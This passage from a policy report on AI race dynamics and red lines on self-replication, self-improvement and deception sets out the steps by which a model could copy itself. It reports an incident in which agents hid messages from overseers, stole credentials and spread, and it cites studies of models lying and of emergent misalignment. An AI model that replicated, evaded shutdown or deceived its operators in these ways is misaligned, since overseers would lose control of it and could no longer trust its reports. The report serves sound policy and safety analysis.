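or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety. With five teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

The result depends on the assumption that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. This matters less when μ is large, because differences in skill then decide the race and a team gains little by taking risks. When μ is close to zero, teams take no precautions at all.

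Knowing more about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. In the example with two teams and full enmity, the risk rises from one half to two thirds if each team learns its own capability or if both capabilities are public. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but one that knows its lead is narrow cuts safety to keep it. Inspectors who check compliance with a red line might therefore do harm if they also revealed that two states were nearly level.

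Theorists disagree about whether adding competitors increases the danger. Armstrong and colleagues found that it usually does. In a model by Polborn (2025), two competitors are enough to create the danger, and adding more makes them less reckless. Polborn also found that the most reckless player alone determines which levels of risky activity can persist. If that holds for states, one government that badly underestimates H could determine how much risk its rivals take.

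### When safer technology leads to more risk

In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, states can also wait. Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, partly by luck. In each period, each state decides whether to use the technology or learn more first. A state that goes ahead can use the most capable version it knows how to build, or a weaker one it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

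Safety research can increase the danger if it makes a riskier system safe enough for a state to choose. Suppose a cautious version of a system has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster that would do its owner 100 units of harm, and a bold version has a 20 percent chance. The bold version is worth 10 units more in the race but adds 18 units of expected harm, so the state uses the cautious one. Researchers then halve the bold version's risk to 10 percent. It now adds only 8 units of expected harm, so the state switches, and the chance of disaster rises from 2 to 10 percent. If the researchers had cut the bold version's risk to 1 percent, the state would also have switched, but the chance of disaster would have fallen from 2 to 1 percent.

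Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It assumes that a state can choose a more dangerous version once safety improves. Safety research is more likely to reduce risk between bitter enemies, because they may already be using the more dangerous version. If that version were worth 25 extra units, the state would have accepted the 20 percent risk from the start, and halving it would only have helped. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore a similar problem, in which a breakthrough makes many AI systems safe with little loss of performance. Risk compensation gives states another reason to agree on limits that sacrifice little capability, because a ban on the more dangerous version would stop them from responding to safer AI by taking more risk.

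The same model predicts that a trailing state will use the risky technology before catching up if the rivals are bitter enemies and the gap is fairly small. The leader may take more risks in response. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the gap is large, the trailing state won't use the technology unless it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the effect in its title among human participants in a laboratory, but governments have advisers and far more to lose, so they may behave differently.

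A leader might be able to persuade the laggard not to gamble by offering it something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The deal can hold without outside enforcement, because a laggard that cheats would lose access to future discoveries. In the simple condition, the deal raises S without the leader having to threaten anyone.

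Other models treat the choice between safety and performance as a way of dividing a budget. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how developers divide their spending between the two when the price of computing power changes. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise gives firms limited resources to divide between safety and speed in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Both models assume that money spent on safety can't also improve performance.

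### When everyone shares the disaster

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains how states can race towards an expected loss. In a simplified version with invented numbers, deploying an advanced AI system carries a 30 percent chance of ruin, in which each state loses 100 units, and a 70 percent chance of a prize worth 20 to the state that deploys first. On average, a state that deploys first loses 16 units. If it waits and its rival deploys, it faces the same chance of ruin with no chance of the prize, and loses 30 on average, so it deploys first to avoid the larger loss.

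Making the disaster worse doesn't change the decision. If the disaster meant a loss of 1,000 units, the state would lose 286 by deploying and 300 by waiting, so deploying would still be better by 14 units. The loss from the disaster counts equally against both options, so it cancels out. Tan calls the conditions in which states deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the disaster gets worse. Tan proposes sharing the prize or making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm to both sides.

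Tan's conclusion depends on assuming that the rival will deploy anyway, that the loser gets almost nothing, and that the danger is the same whoever deploys. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of states that can still choose whether to race. They found that cooperation can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple formula for that earlier stage. Let W be the value of winning, D the cost of losing control, and q the probability that the winner loses control. If the rival holds back, a state gains by building only when (1 − q)W is greater than qD, so mutual restraint is stable when

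q > W/(W + D)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, q has to exceed 10 percent. But if the rival does build, the state does better by building too whenever q is below 100 percent, because the danger cancels out just as it does in Tan's model. The essay and Tan therefore largely agree about how the game works, but differ on whether each side already assumes the other is racing.

Roussel and colleagues work out how severe the disaster would have to be for states to stop racing. In their model, two states are developing superintelligence, and each either pauses to make its system completely safe or races, accepting a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Their C is the cost of catastrophe, compared with a safe victory worth 1. For two evenly matched states with a winner who takes everything and little uncertainty about the outcome, their formulas give two thresholds:

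- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state does what it expects the other to do.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8. When one state is ahead, it may pause while the state behind races to overtake it. The result depends on allowing C to exceed the value of the prize, which Armstrong and colleagues' model did not allow. It also depends on the pausing state's chance of winning safely, because two states that both pause still get superintelligence eventually.

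### How quickly a rival finds out

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit a stag hunt, though a company loses nothing by saying this while it continues to race.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses the exchange to introduce a model of two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop for good. Development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the proportional gain in profit from continuing. In one example, the firms may continue until the rate of disaster reaches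 0.8 per unit of time, but they would stop at 0.3 if market share didn't depend on being ahead.

When firms are slow to learn whether a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the other carries on and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, the firms can settle into racing forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because firms that moderately trust each other may then each wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops early.

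In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can also slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, and danger appears when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. The top speed of development is 1. The outcome depends on where the hazard of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, falls relative to two cutoffs:

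(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a pact to keep pace with safety research, because they both do better racing than holding back. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so a permanent race is no longer stable.

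Detection matters most between the cutoffs. If firms can hide new models until they deploy them, a pact between the cutoffs survives only if the delay is short enough. Below the lower cutoff, even full openness cannot sustain restraint, and above the upper one, restraint can last however long the delay. Similarly, in the simple condition, p is decisive only when G is between H and H + S.

In both papers, each side can respond to what it learns about the other. This is why openness is more useful here than in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams choose once and can't retaliate. Both papers are about firms seeking profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

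### Safety as a drag and the value of an unsafe win

Some arguments about the AI race treat safety only as something that slows development. If skipping it did the state no harm, H would be zero, and the state would do the minimum unless inspectors were likely to catch it. Whether it kept any red line with a compliance cost would then depend on p and S. The prisoner's dilemma in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* works in much this way.

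The results change if a team that wins and then causes a disaster gets nothing, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Safety still slows teams down in that model, but in the example above, even two teams with full enmity each keep half of the possible precautions. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, an unsafe win is worse than nothing for the winner, and if the loss is large enough, states pause without any agreement.

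But Tan's model shows that the prospect of a worthless victory is not enough to restrain a state if its rival's unsafe victory would ruin it as well. A state has a reason to hold back only if doing so reduces its own risk. This is more likely when a failure mainly harms the state that deployed the system. If an AI planner hides its mistakes from a general, or copies of a program clog a country's military networks, that state suffers whatever its rivals do, and it can avoid the harm by not deploying the system. When a disaster would destroy every country, a state has much less reason to hold back once it believes a rival will take the risk anyway. Assurance about the rival therefore matters most for the worst disasters, even though every government most wants to avoid them.

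All these models also assume that restraint reduces performance or growth. If the alignment tax were negative, G could fall below zero, and a state would comply even if it thought its rival was cheating.

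## What would a state lose without self-replicating or self-improving AI?

Proposals usually restrict autonomous replication and autonomous self-improvement in the same sentence, but a state would lose very different things under each restriction. Without self-replicating AI, it would mainly lose one kind of cyberweapon, and states have had bad experiences with earlier, simpler versions of that weapon. Requiring human approval for self-improvement would slow the research behind every other AI capability. The slowdown is probably small today but could become very large.

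### What replication requires

An AI model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. To replicate, a system has to obtain its own weights, find a computer that can run them, copy and start them there, and keep the new copy running when people try to remove it. It also needs either money to rent the computer or the hacking skill to break into one. The UK AI Security Institute tested these abilities separately in RepliBench, a set of evaluations it published in 2025.

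An AI system that can do each step of replication may still fail at the whole task. If it gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time, it will complete all ten in a row only about 35 percent of the time. But it can often try again, so a high failure rate may only slow it down. The number of copies grows as long as each one makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody deletes it.

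Newer tests come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) looks at cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models completed the whole process. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will reach the same level by the end of 2026.

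These tests were simplified, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps. The results show that models can copy themselves where defences are weak, but provide less evidence about whether they could do so on a well-guarded military network.

A treaty's effect depends heavily on whether it bans the ability to self-replicate or only copying without approval. If it banned the ability and inspectors used tests like Anthropic's, then GLM-5.2 and every stronger model would already be illegal.

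### Why a state might want it

The best military argument for self-replicating AI is that it could work inside networks its operators can't reach. An enemy's air defences or weapons laboratories may have no connection to the internet, so attackers might get a program inside once but couldn't steer it afterwards. Worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, have long been able to spread in such networks, but an ordinary worm can use only the methods its programmers gave it. Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI replicator could work out how to use unfamiliar devices on its own. That would be very useful to an intelligence agency that knew little about the target network.

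Self-replicating AI might also survive an attack on the computers it started from. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the data centres used for frontier AI are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, so rivals could sabotage them. A government that expected such an attack might want agents that could move to other machines without waiting for orders, especially if the attack also cut off its headquarters.

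Both arguments have practical weaknesses. A model is bulky to carry. Even at four bits per parameter, a 9-billion-parameter model would take up about 4.5 gigabytes, roughly nine thousand times the size of the best-known military worm. The enemy might also obtain the model's weights, because every infected machine would hold a copy. A state could protect its best model by using a public one, but the enemy could then study the same model in advance. Agents that survived by hiding on television boxes would also be much less capable than the system that had filled a data centre.

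### Stuxnet and NotPetya

States have already released self-spreading programs, and two of them spread beyond their intended targets. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked the equipment controlling centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Investigators attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm travelled partly on USB drives. It probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, but it also spread to computers around the world.

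Stuxnet did little damage outside Iran because its developers had designed it to attack only a particular arrangement of industrial equipment and to stop spreading after a set date. Its escape onto other people's computers still harmed the operation, because security companies could then take the worm apart and publish how it worked.

NotPetya had no such limits. Russian military intelligence released it in June 2017 through an update to accounting software popular in Ukraine. It spread quickly through the networks of companies that did business there and made their computers unusable. Victims included the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and an American government assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. It also hit Rosneft, an oil company controlled by the Russian state.

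Neither program used AI. An AI replicator could have the same kinds of limits as Stuxnet, but its developers would have more trouble predicting its behavior because it would choose some of its own methods. They would also struggle to recall it. Zhou and Freeman note that a replicator on household devices would have no central point to switch off, though its numbers might take days to double.

A slow replicator can still be hard to eliminate. Suppose one has a million copies and their number doubles every three days. If its makers delete 99 percent of them, the remaining 10,000 will grow back to a million in about 20 days, if there are enough vulnerable devices. To eliminate it, the makers would have to keep deleting copies faster than new ones appeared, on computers that belong to other people in other countries.

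Developers have struggled to stop agents even on their own machines. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in *Import AI 468* a 2026 incident in which agents at OpenAI started leaving messages for each other in a shared file store. OpenAI deleted the messages, revoked stolen credentials and fixed the flaw, but the agents later broke into more of its systems, and the incident spread to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Clark remarked that there was no "simple off button".

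The incident also involved China, but only because an open-source model from Z.ai helped contain the agents, as Xiao (2026) reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that a government could mistake an unintended cyber action by an AI system for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A state that released a self-spreading AI weapon would run this risk in every country the weapon reached.

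### Which benefits need self-replication?

Most of the military advantage of many AI agents comes from authorised copies, which people create, deploy and can shut down. An intelligence agency that wants ten thousand analysts to read intercepted messages can start ten thousand copies of a model on its own servers. An army can load the same model onto every drone before take-off. The engineers know where the copies are, so they can replace them if the model turns out to have a fault.

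Authorised copies can also survive the loss of a data centre. A government can store the weights at several sites and set up an automatic switch, so that one site takes over when another stops responding. Nobody needs to approve the switch, because people have already chosen the sites, the number of copies and the conditions for switching. If an attack had a 50 percent chance of destroying each of five sites, independently of the others, at least one would survive about 97 percent of the time. The odds would be worse if one software flaw could disable all five, so the sites would need different defences.

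Setting up such a switch should count as human approval. It probably also meets the Beijing scientists' requirement for human assistance, but a treaty could remove any doubt by listing automatic backup as a permitted use.

An attack on an isolated network is the difficult case. A commander could authorise an AI system to make up to 500 copies of itself on one named network and order them all to stop after 30 days, limits that would resemble those on Stuxnet. The system might have approval for every copy it made, but nobody would be there to help it copy itself, and the commander couldn't check that it had stayed on the right network. The Global Call's example could permit such an operation, but the Beijing wording probably would not. An open-ended order to spread wherever the system found useful would be hard to reconcile with either.

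Even under the stricter wording, a state could keep ordinary worms, because the red line applies only to AI systems. It would lose the extra adaptability that AI could give a worm where its operators couldn't reach it. That could be a serious loss for an agency that specialises in attacking isolated networks, but it is a small one for the armed forces as a whole. Most governments would probably benefit if their rivals gave up that adaptability too.

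### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Self-improvement matters far more to strategic capability than self-replication does. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish today's AI-assisted research from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do the research without humans. They argue that a country which started a recursion might get so far ahead that a rival only months behind could never catch up. The country might also lose control of the result, because AI systems would design their successors with very little human oversight.

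The best evidence on how close companies are to self-improving AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the staff found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors.

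The published estimate rests mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was.

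METR's staff also judged AI responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they were confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much a total ban on AI help with AI research would slow a developer. If progress is running at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old rate, so the developer would lose 40 percent of its current speed. If progress is actually running at 1.4 times its old rate and AI still accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the loss would be about 23 percent. A rule that only required human approval should slow the developer much less, because the people who used AI to achieve this speed-up could keep using it.

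Individual researchers have probably sped up much more than overall progress has. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, gives the reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve partly because developers use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.

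Finding those methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter about equally, as Cotra assumes, labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or four to nine times. She raises this to roughly ten times because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Kwa (2026), also at METR, based his estimate on the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, and if the code is as good as before, he calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Research output has perhaps doubled or tripled while code output rose eightfold, which shows how much work other than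 coding still matters.

### Can AI choose the experiments?

A state would lose little under a human-approval rule if people were needed to direct the research anyway. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether they are needed, using eight research tasks such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. One AI system designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every test, runs the experiments. Each attempt can use one advanced graphics chip for up to 40 hours and can last up to 120 hours in total. The researchers paid 24 human experts to attempt the tasks with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

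Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts to reach the same result (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an attempt cost about one-thirtieth as much. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results has grown more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found that every component was already in the existing literature. The same was true of the human submissions. When the researchers withheld the scoring method from two models on four tasks, the models' efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could have been due to chance. Real research often lacks a clear score, so the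 headline figure may overstate what AI could do without people.

TasteVal did not test the choice of which problems to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that human researchers later wrote in four fields. The AI systems identified the general directions fairly well but were much worse at turning them into the specific approaches that people pursued. The comparison measures agreement with human choices, and an unusual proposal might still be good.

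AI systems are already quite good at some of the work of improving other models. Clark reports results on PostTrainBench, which measures how much an AI agent can improve an existing model in ten hours on one chip. The best score rose from 9.9 percent in September 2025 to 44.7 percent for a 2026 system from the company Intology, compared with a human standard of 51.1 percent. Intology's system reached 51.6 percent on an extended version of the test, using more than 4,000 hours of chip time.

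People still seem to contribute a good deal to AI research, though less in narrow tasks with clear scores. A state that required human approval today would mostly be requiring what its laboratories already do. It would give up more if AI also became better than people at choosing which problems to work on.

### The cost of waiting for approval

Suppose that a research cycle takes time T and that the researchers then wait time A for a person to approve the next one. The share of research speed they lose is

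A/(T + A)

TasteVal allows 120 hours in total, which is a convenient value for T. The second column shows the results if AI made the same work ten times faster but people took as long as before to approve it.

| Wait for approval | Speed lost with a 120-hour cycle | Speed lost with a 12-hour cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2% | 14% |
| 1 day | 17% | 67% |
| 1 week | 58% | 93% |
| 2 weeks | 74% | 97% |

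The loss grows as humans become the slowest step. If cycle time halved every three months, as TasteVal's measure of efficiency has, a 120-hour cycle would take 7.5 hours after a year. Adding a one-day wait to each cycle would then reduce its speed by 76 percent. Cycles in real laboratories would probably shorten more slowly, since large training runs take a long time and some experiments can't be hurried.

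A reader of Kwa's note argued that if a researcher spent half their time on work other than coding, and AI could neither speed up nor replace that work, then even instant coding could at most double the researcher's output. A legal requirement for human approval would deliberately create this kind of bottleneck.

But a laboratory that has to wait between cycles can still work much faster than it does today. With 120-hour cycles and no wait, it can run 73 cycles a year. With 12-hour cycles and a one-day wait after each, it can run about 243. That is a third of the 730 it could run without the waiting rule, but more than three times its current output. If its rivals follow the same rule, it may lose nothing relative to them, but a rival that secretly ignores the rule can work three times as fast.

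How much approval slows research also depends on what people have to approve. If a 120-hour project contained 20 experiments and each needed a one-day wait, the laboratory would wait 480 extra hours and lose 80 percent of its speed. If only each new model needed approval, and a model took 90 days to develop, a two-week review would reduce speed by about 13 percent. If AI cut development to nine days, the same review would reduce speed by 61 percent.

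### Can a human-approval rule stay cheap?

People who think a state could follow the rule without losing much capability would first point out that laboratories can plan around the waiting. Researchers could ask for approval of a whole programme of experiments at once, or work on one project while another was under review, so their computers would rarely stand idle. This helps only partly because, as Jaffe and Sherburn explain, more computers allow more experiments in each round, but a longer run allows more rounds, and researchers can learn from each round before starting the next. A laboratory that waits a week between rounds can't make up for the delay entirely by running more experiments at once.

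Review can also save time by stopping useless experiments. If reviewers reject a share w of the proposed cycles, all of which would have been useless, the rule causes no net delay as long as the wait is no longer than w times the cycle length T. If one proposal in ten is useless, reviewers have 12 hours when cycles take 120 hours and just over an hour when cycles take 12.

There is some evidence that human reviewers would help. In TasteVal, the strongest human researchers measured how much results varied by chance before trusting a small improvement, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. But TasteVal also found Opus 5.5 more efficient overall than the best experts, so a reviewer who often overruled it might well reject good experiments. Reviewers would also disagree with one another. Anthropic built its TASTE benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, concentrating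 on cases where human researchers agreed. It still estimated that researchers would match the benchmark's preferred choices only 77 percent of the time.

Skipping human approval also carries risks. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to threaten sabotage against any rival that begins recursive AI self-improvement, and they argue that even allies would have good reason for alarm. If those threats were credible, a government that skipped approval might lose its data centres before it gained much from the extra speed. It would also risk losing control of the systems it built.

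The opposing view is that the advantage would come from removing people. Cotra argues that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability of runaway progress driven by better research judgement alone rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations because the results depend on the trend continuing and carrying over to frontier research.

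On these forecasts, a rule that slowed a laboratory by a few percent in 2026 could take away most of its potential speed within a year or two. Leaders would be most tempted to drop the rule when they believed a rival was about to pull ahead. Companies already face a similar temptation. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, while METR's staff were measuring how much his own company had sped up.

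A government could limit the delay by requiring approval less often, but each approval would then cover more. If officials spend one day on a review after every 30 days of research, the laboratory loses only about 3 percent of its speed. If AI makes research ten times faster, that percentage stays the same, but each review must cover what used to be 300 days of work. Officials could let AI systems check most of it if they could trust those systems to report honestly. Otherwise, they would have to choose between slowing the research and approving changes they didn't understand.

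## Can a state forbid AI that deceives its operators and still deceive its enemies?

Officials who use AI to check other AI need it to report honestly, and the red line on deceptive AI is meant to ensure that it does. People who expect this limit to take away little strategic capability argue that it doesn't cover deception ordered by the AI's operators, so an army could promise never to build AI that lies to its own officers and still use AI to lie to an enemy's.

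Under the Beijing wording, a state can forbid AI that deceives its operators and still use AI to deceive its enemies. In practice, this requires a model that can mislead one party and stay honest with another. If a model that deceives enemies also starts deceiving its operators, a state that wanted to keep the red line would have to give up some of the deception it orders.

### What deception is worth to a state

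Armed forces plan deception as a normal part of operations. *WiP* (2024), a work-in-progress paper on cyber defence, quotes the US military's definition, which covers actions that deliberately mislead enemy decision makers so that what they do, or fail to do, helps the American mission. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) summarises the theory of the strategists Bell and Whaley, who divided the methods of deception into "showing the false", such as with a dummy tank, and "hiding the true", such as with a camouflage net.

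AI makes some ways of deceiving an enemy easier. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes how a force could publish synthetic pictures of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, to mislead an opponent about where its launchers are and how many it has, without building decoys. Intelligence agencies could also use a language model to write as thousands of false identities and keep a record of what each had said, whereas a human officer can keep up only a few.

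In cyber defence, a honeypot is a fake system that attracts intruders, wastes their time and exposes their methods. According to *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025), attackers are more likely to engage with realistic decoys, which also yield more intelligence. A language model could fill a honeypot with plausible files and answer the intruder's messages. Deception also helps in bargaining. A government that would settle for 60 missiles may insist that it needs 90, and it would be worse off if its AI negotiator gave the true figure when asked.

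All these uses depend on the deceiving side knowing the truth. A general who lost track of which launchers were fake might plan an attack that relied on them. Deception ordered by a state is therefore more useful when the AI system is honest with its operators, which is the best argument that the red line does not reduce a state's strategic capability.

### Cicero and later game players

Cicero, which Meta published in November 2022, was the best-known early test of an AI negotiator. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players make private agreements, then write down their moves and reveal them all at once. Nothing forces them to keep their word. Cicero played 40 games in an online league and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

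Meta had tried to make Cicero honest. One part of the system predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, and a language model then wrote messages that were supposed to match those plans. But Cicero kept planning after sending a message, so it could break a promise that had matched its plan at the time. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a later study of Cicero's play, counts a broken commitment as deception even without intent to deceive, because the promise still changed what the other player believed and did.

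*AI Deception* (2023) describes a game of Diplomacy in which Meta's AI, Cicero, played France and agreed with Germany to trick England. Cicero convinced England that it would protect the North Sea, then told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. The paper concludes that AI can learn to deceive even when its makers try to build it to be honest. The game is weaker evidence that AI will deceive its operators, because Cicero misled rival players in a game where people expect bluffing, and the paper's examples don't show it misleading Meta.

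Later systems are more capable but not uniformly better at deception. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports attempts to train models to win games in which some players hide their roles. Results varied widely between games. In Spyfall, where players question each other to find out who doesn't know a secret, the average reward was about 0.40 out of 1 and the final reward was only about 0.50.

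Models also deceive opponents without being told to. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a strategy game announced their next move before making it. They lied in 44 percent of announcements when the rules did not give them permission to lie, and in 65 percent when the rules did. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another.

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) put four agents in a game with four rooms. Three rooms had food, and agents lost points for entering the fourth. Only one agent knew which room was dangerous. Across eight leading models, that agent deceived the others in 73 percent of games, although the rate ranged from 6 percent for one model to 100 percent for three others. The study defined deception broadly, to include staying silent. Because the game rewarded secrecy, the results show that models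 will mislead competitors when they benefit from doing so, which is roughly what a state would want from a system it used against an enemy.

### Lying to one party and reporting to another

Some evidence suggests that models can deceive an adversary and still be honest with their operators. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), models told to deceive a counterpart later admitted it to the evaluators in 82 percent of the cases where they had made a false claim. The rate ranged from 18 to 100 percent depending on the model. A state could choose a model near the top of that range, but a commander using one near the bottom would seldom learn what it had told the enemy.

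Skill at lying may also be separable from the inclination to lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. The researchers first checked that the model knew what a customer was owed, such as a refund, then gave it either a business reason to deny the claim or a direct order to do so. They also trained models with a reward based on how well they deceived. After this training, the lies the models still told in ordinary conversations succeeded more often, but the models did not lie measurably more often than before when they had a business reason to. If that held for military systems, a state could train a better liar without getting one that lied more often unprompted. However, the experiment covered only customer service and one kind of training, so the result may not apply to war.

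### How narrow training spreads

Other research gives reasons to doubt such a clean separation. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, or trained finished models further, on examples of computer code with security flaws. In the examples, the user hadn't asked for flawed code and the assistant never mentioned the flaws. The models then lied about facts, gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

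The effect extends to honesty under pressure. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on wrong answers in mathematics, medicine or coding, then tested whether it would contradict its stated beliefs when given a reason to. On one set of factual questions, its honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on incorrect mathematics. On another set, about disinformation, it scored higher after training on the incorrect mathematics.

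A small amount of bad training data was sometimes enough to make a model less honest. When bad medical answers made up 1 percent of an otherwise normal training set, one model's honesty score fell by 25 percent and another's by 8 percent. Scores on general ability hardly changed. Even with 20 percent bad data, one model scored 69.5 on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 69.8 without it. A military laboratory that checked only whether its model still did its job would therefore miss the change in honesty.

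Training a model to persuade an audience can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers and voters. Sales rose 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing rose 14.0 percent. In the simulated elections, vote share rose 4.9 percent and disinformation rose 22.3 percent. The models had instructions to remain truthful throughout. A state that trained a model only to negotiate good terms might therefore get deception that none of its officials had commanded.

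*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) examines how far strengthening one trait in a model changes others. The researchers took 24 traits, such as power-seeking and cooperation, and used prompts or training to strengthen one at a time in three models, for a total of 240 runs. The other traits typically shifted about a quarter as much as the targeted one. Even strengthening harmless traits had side effects. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

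Spillover was also hard to predict. The best predictor of how training would change one model was how the same training had changed others, with a correlation of 0.71. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, based on a description of the experiment, had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the results. A government could use the better method by training several models and comparing them, but it would have to pay to train each one.

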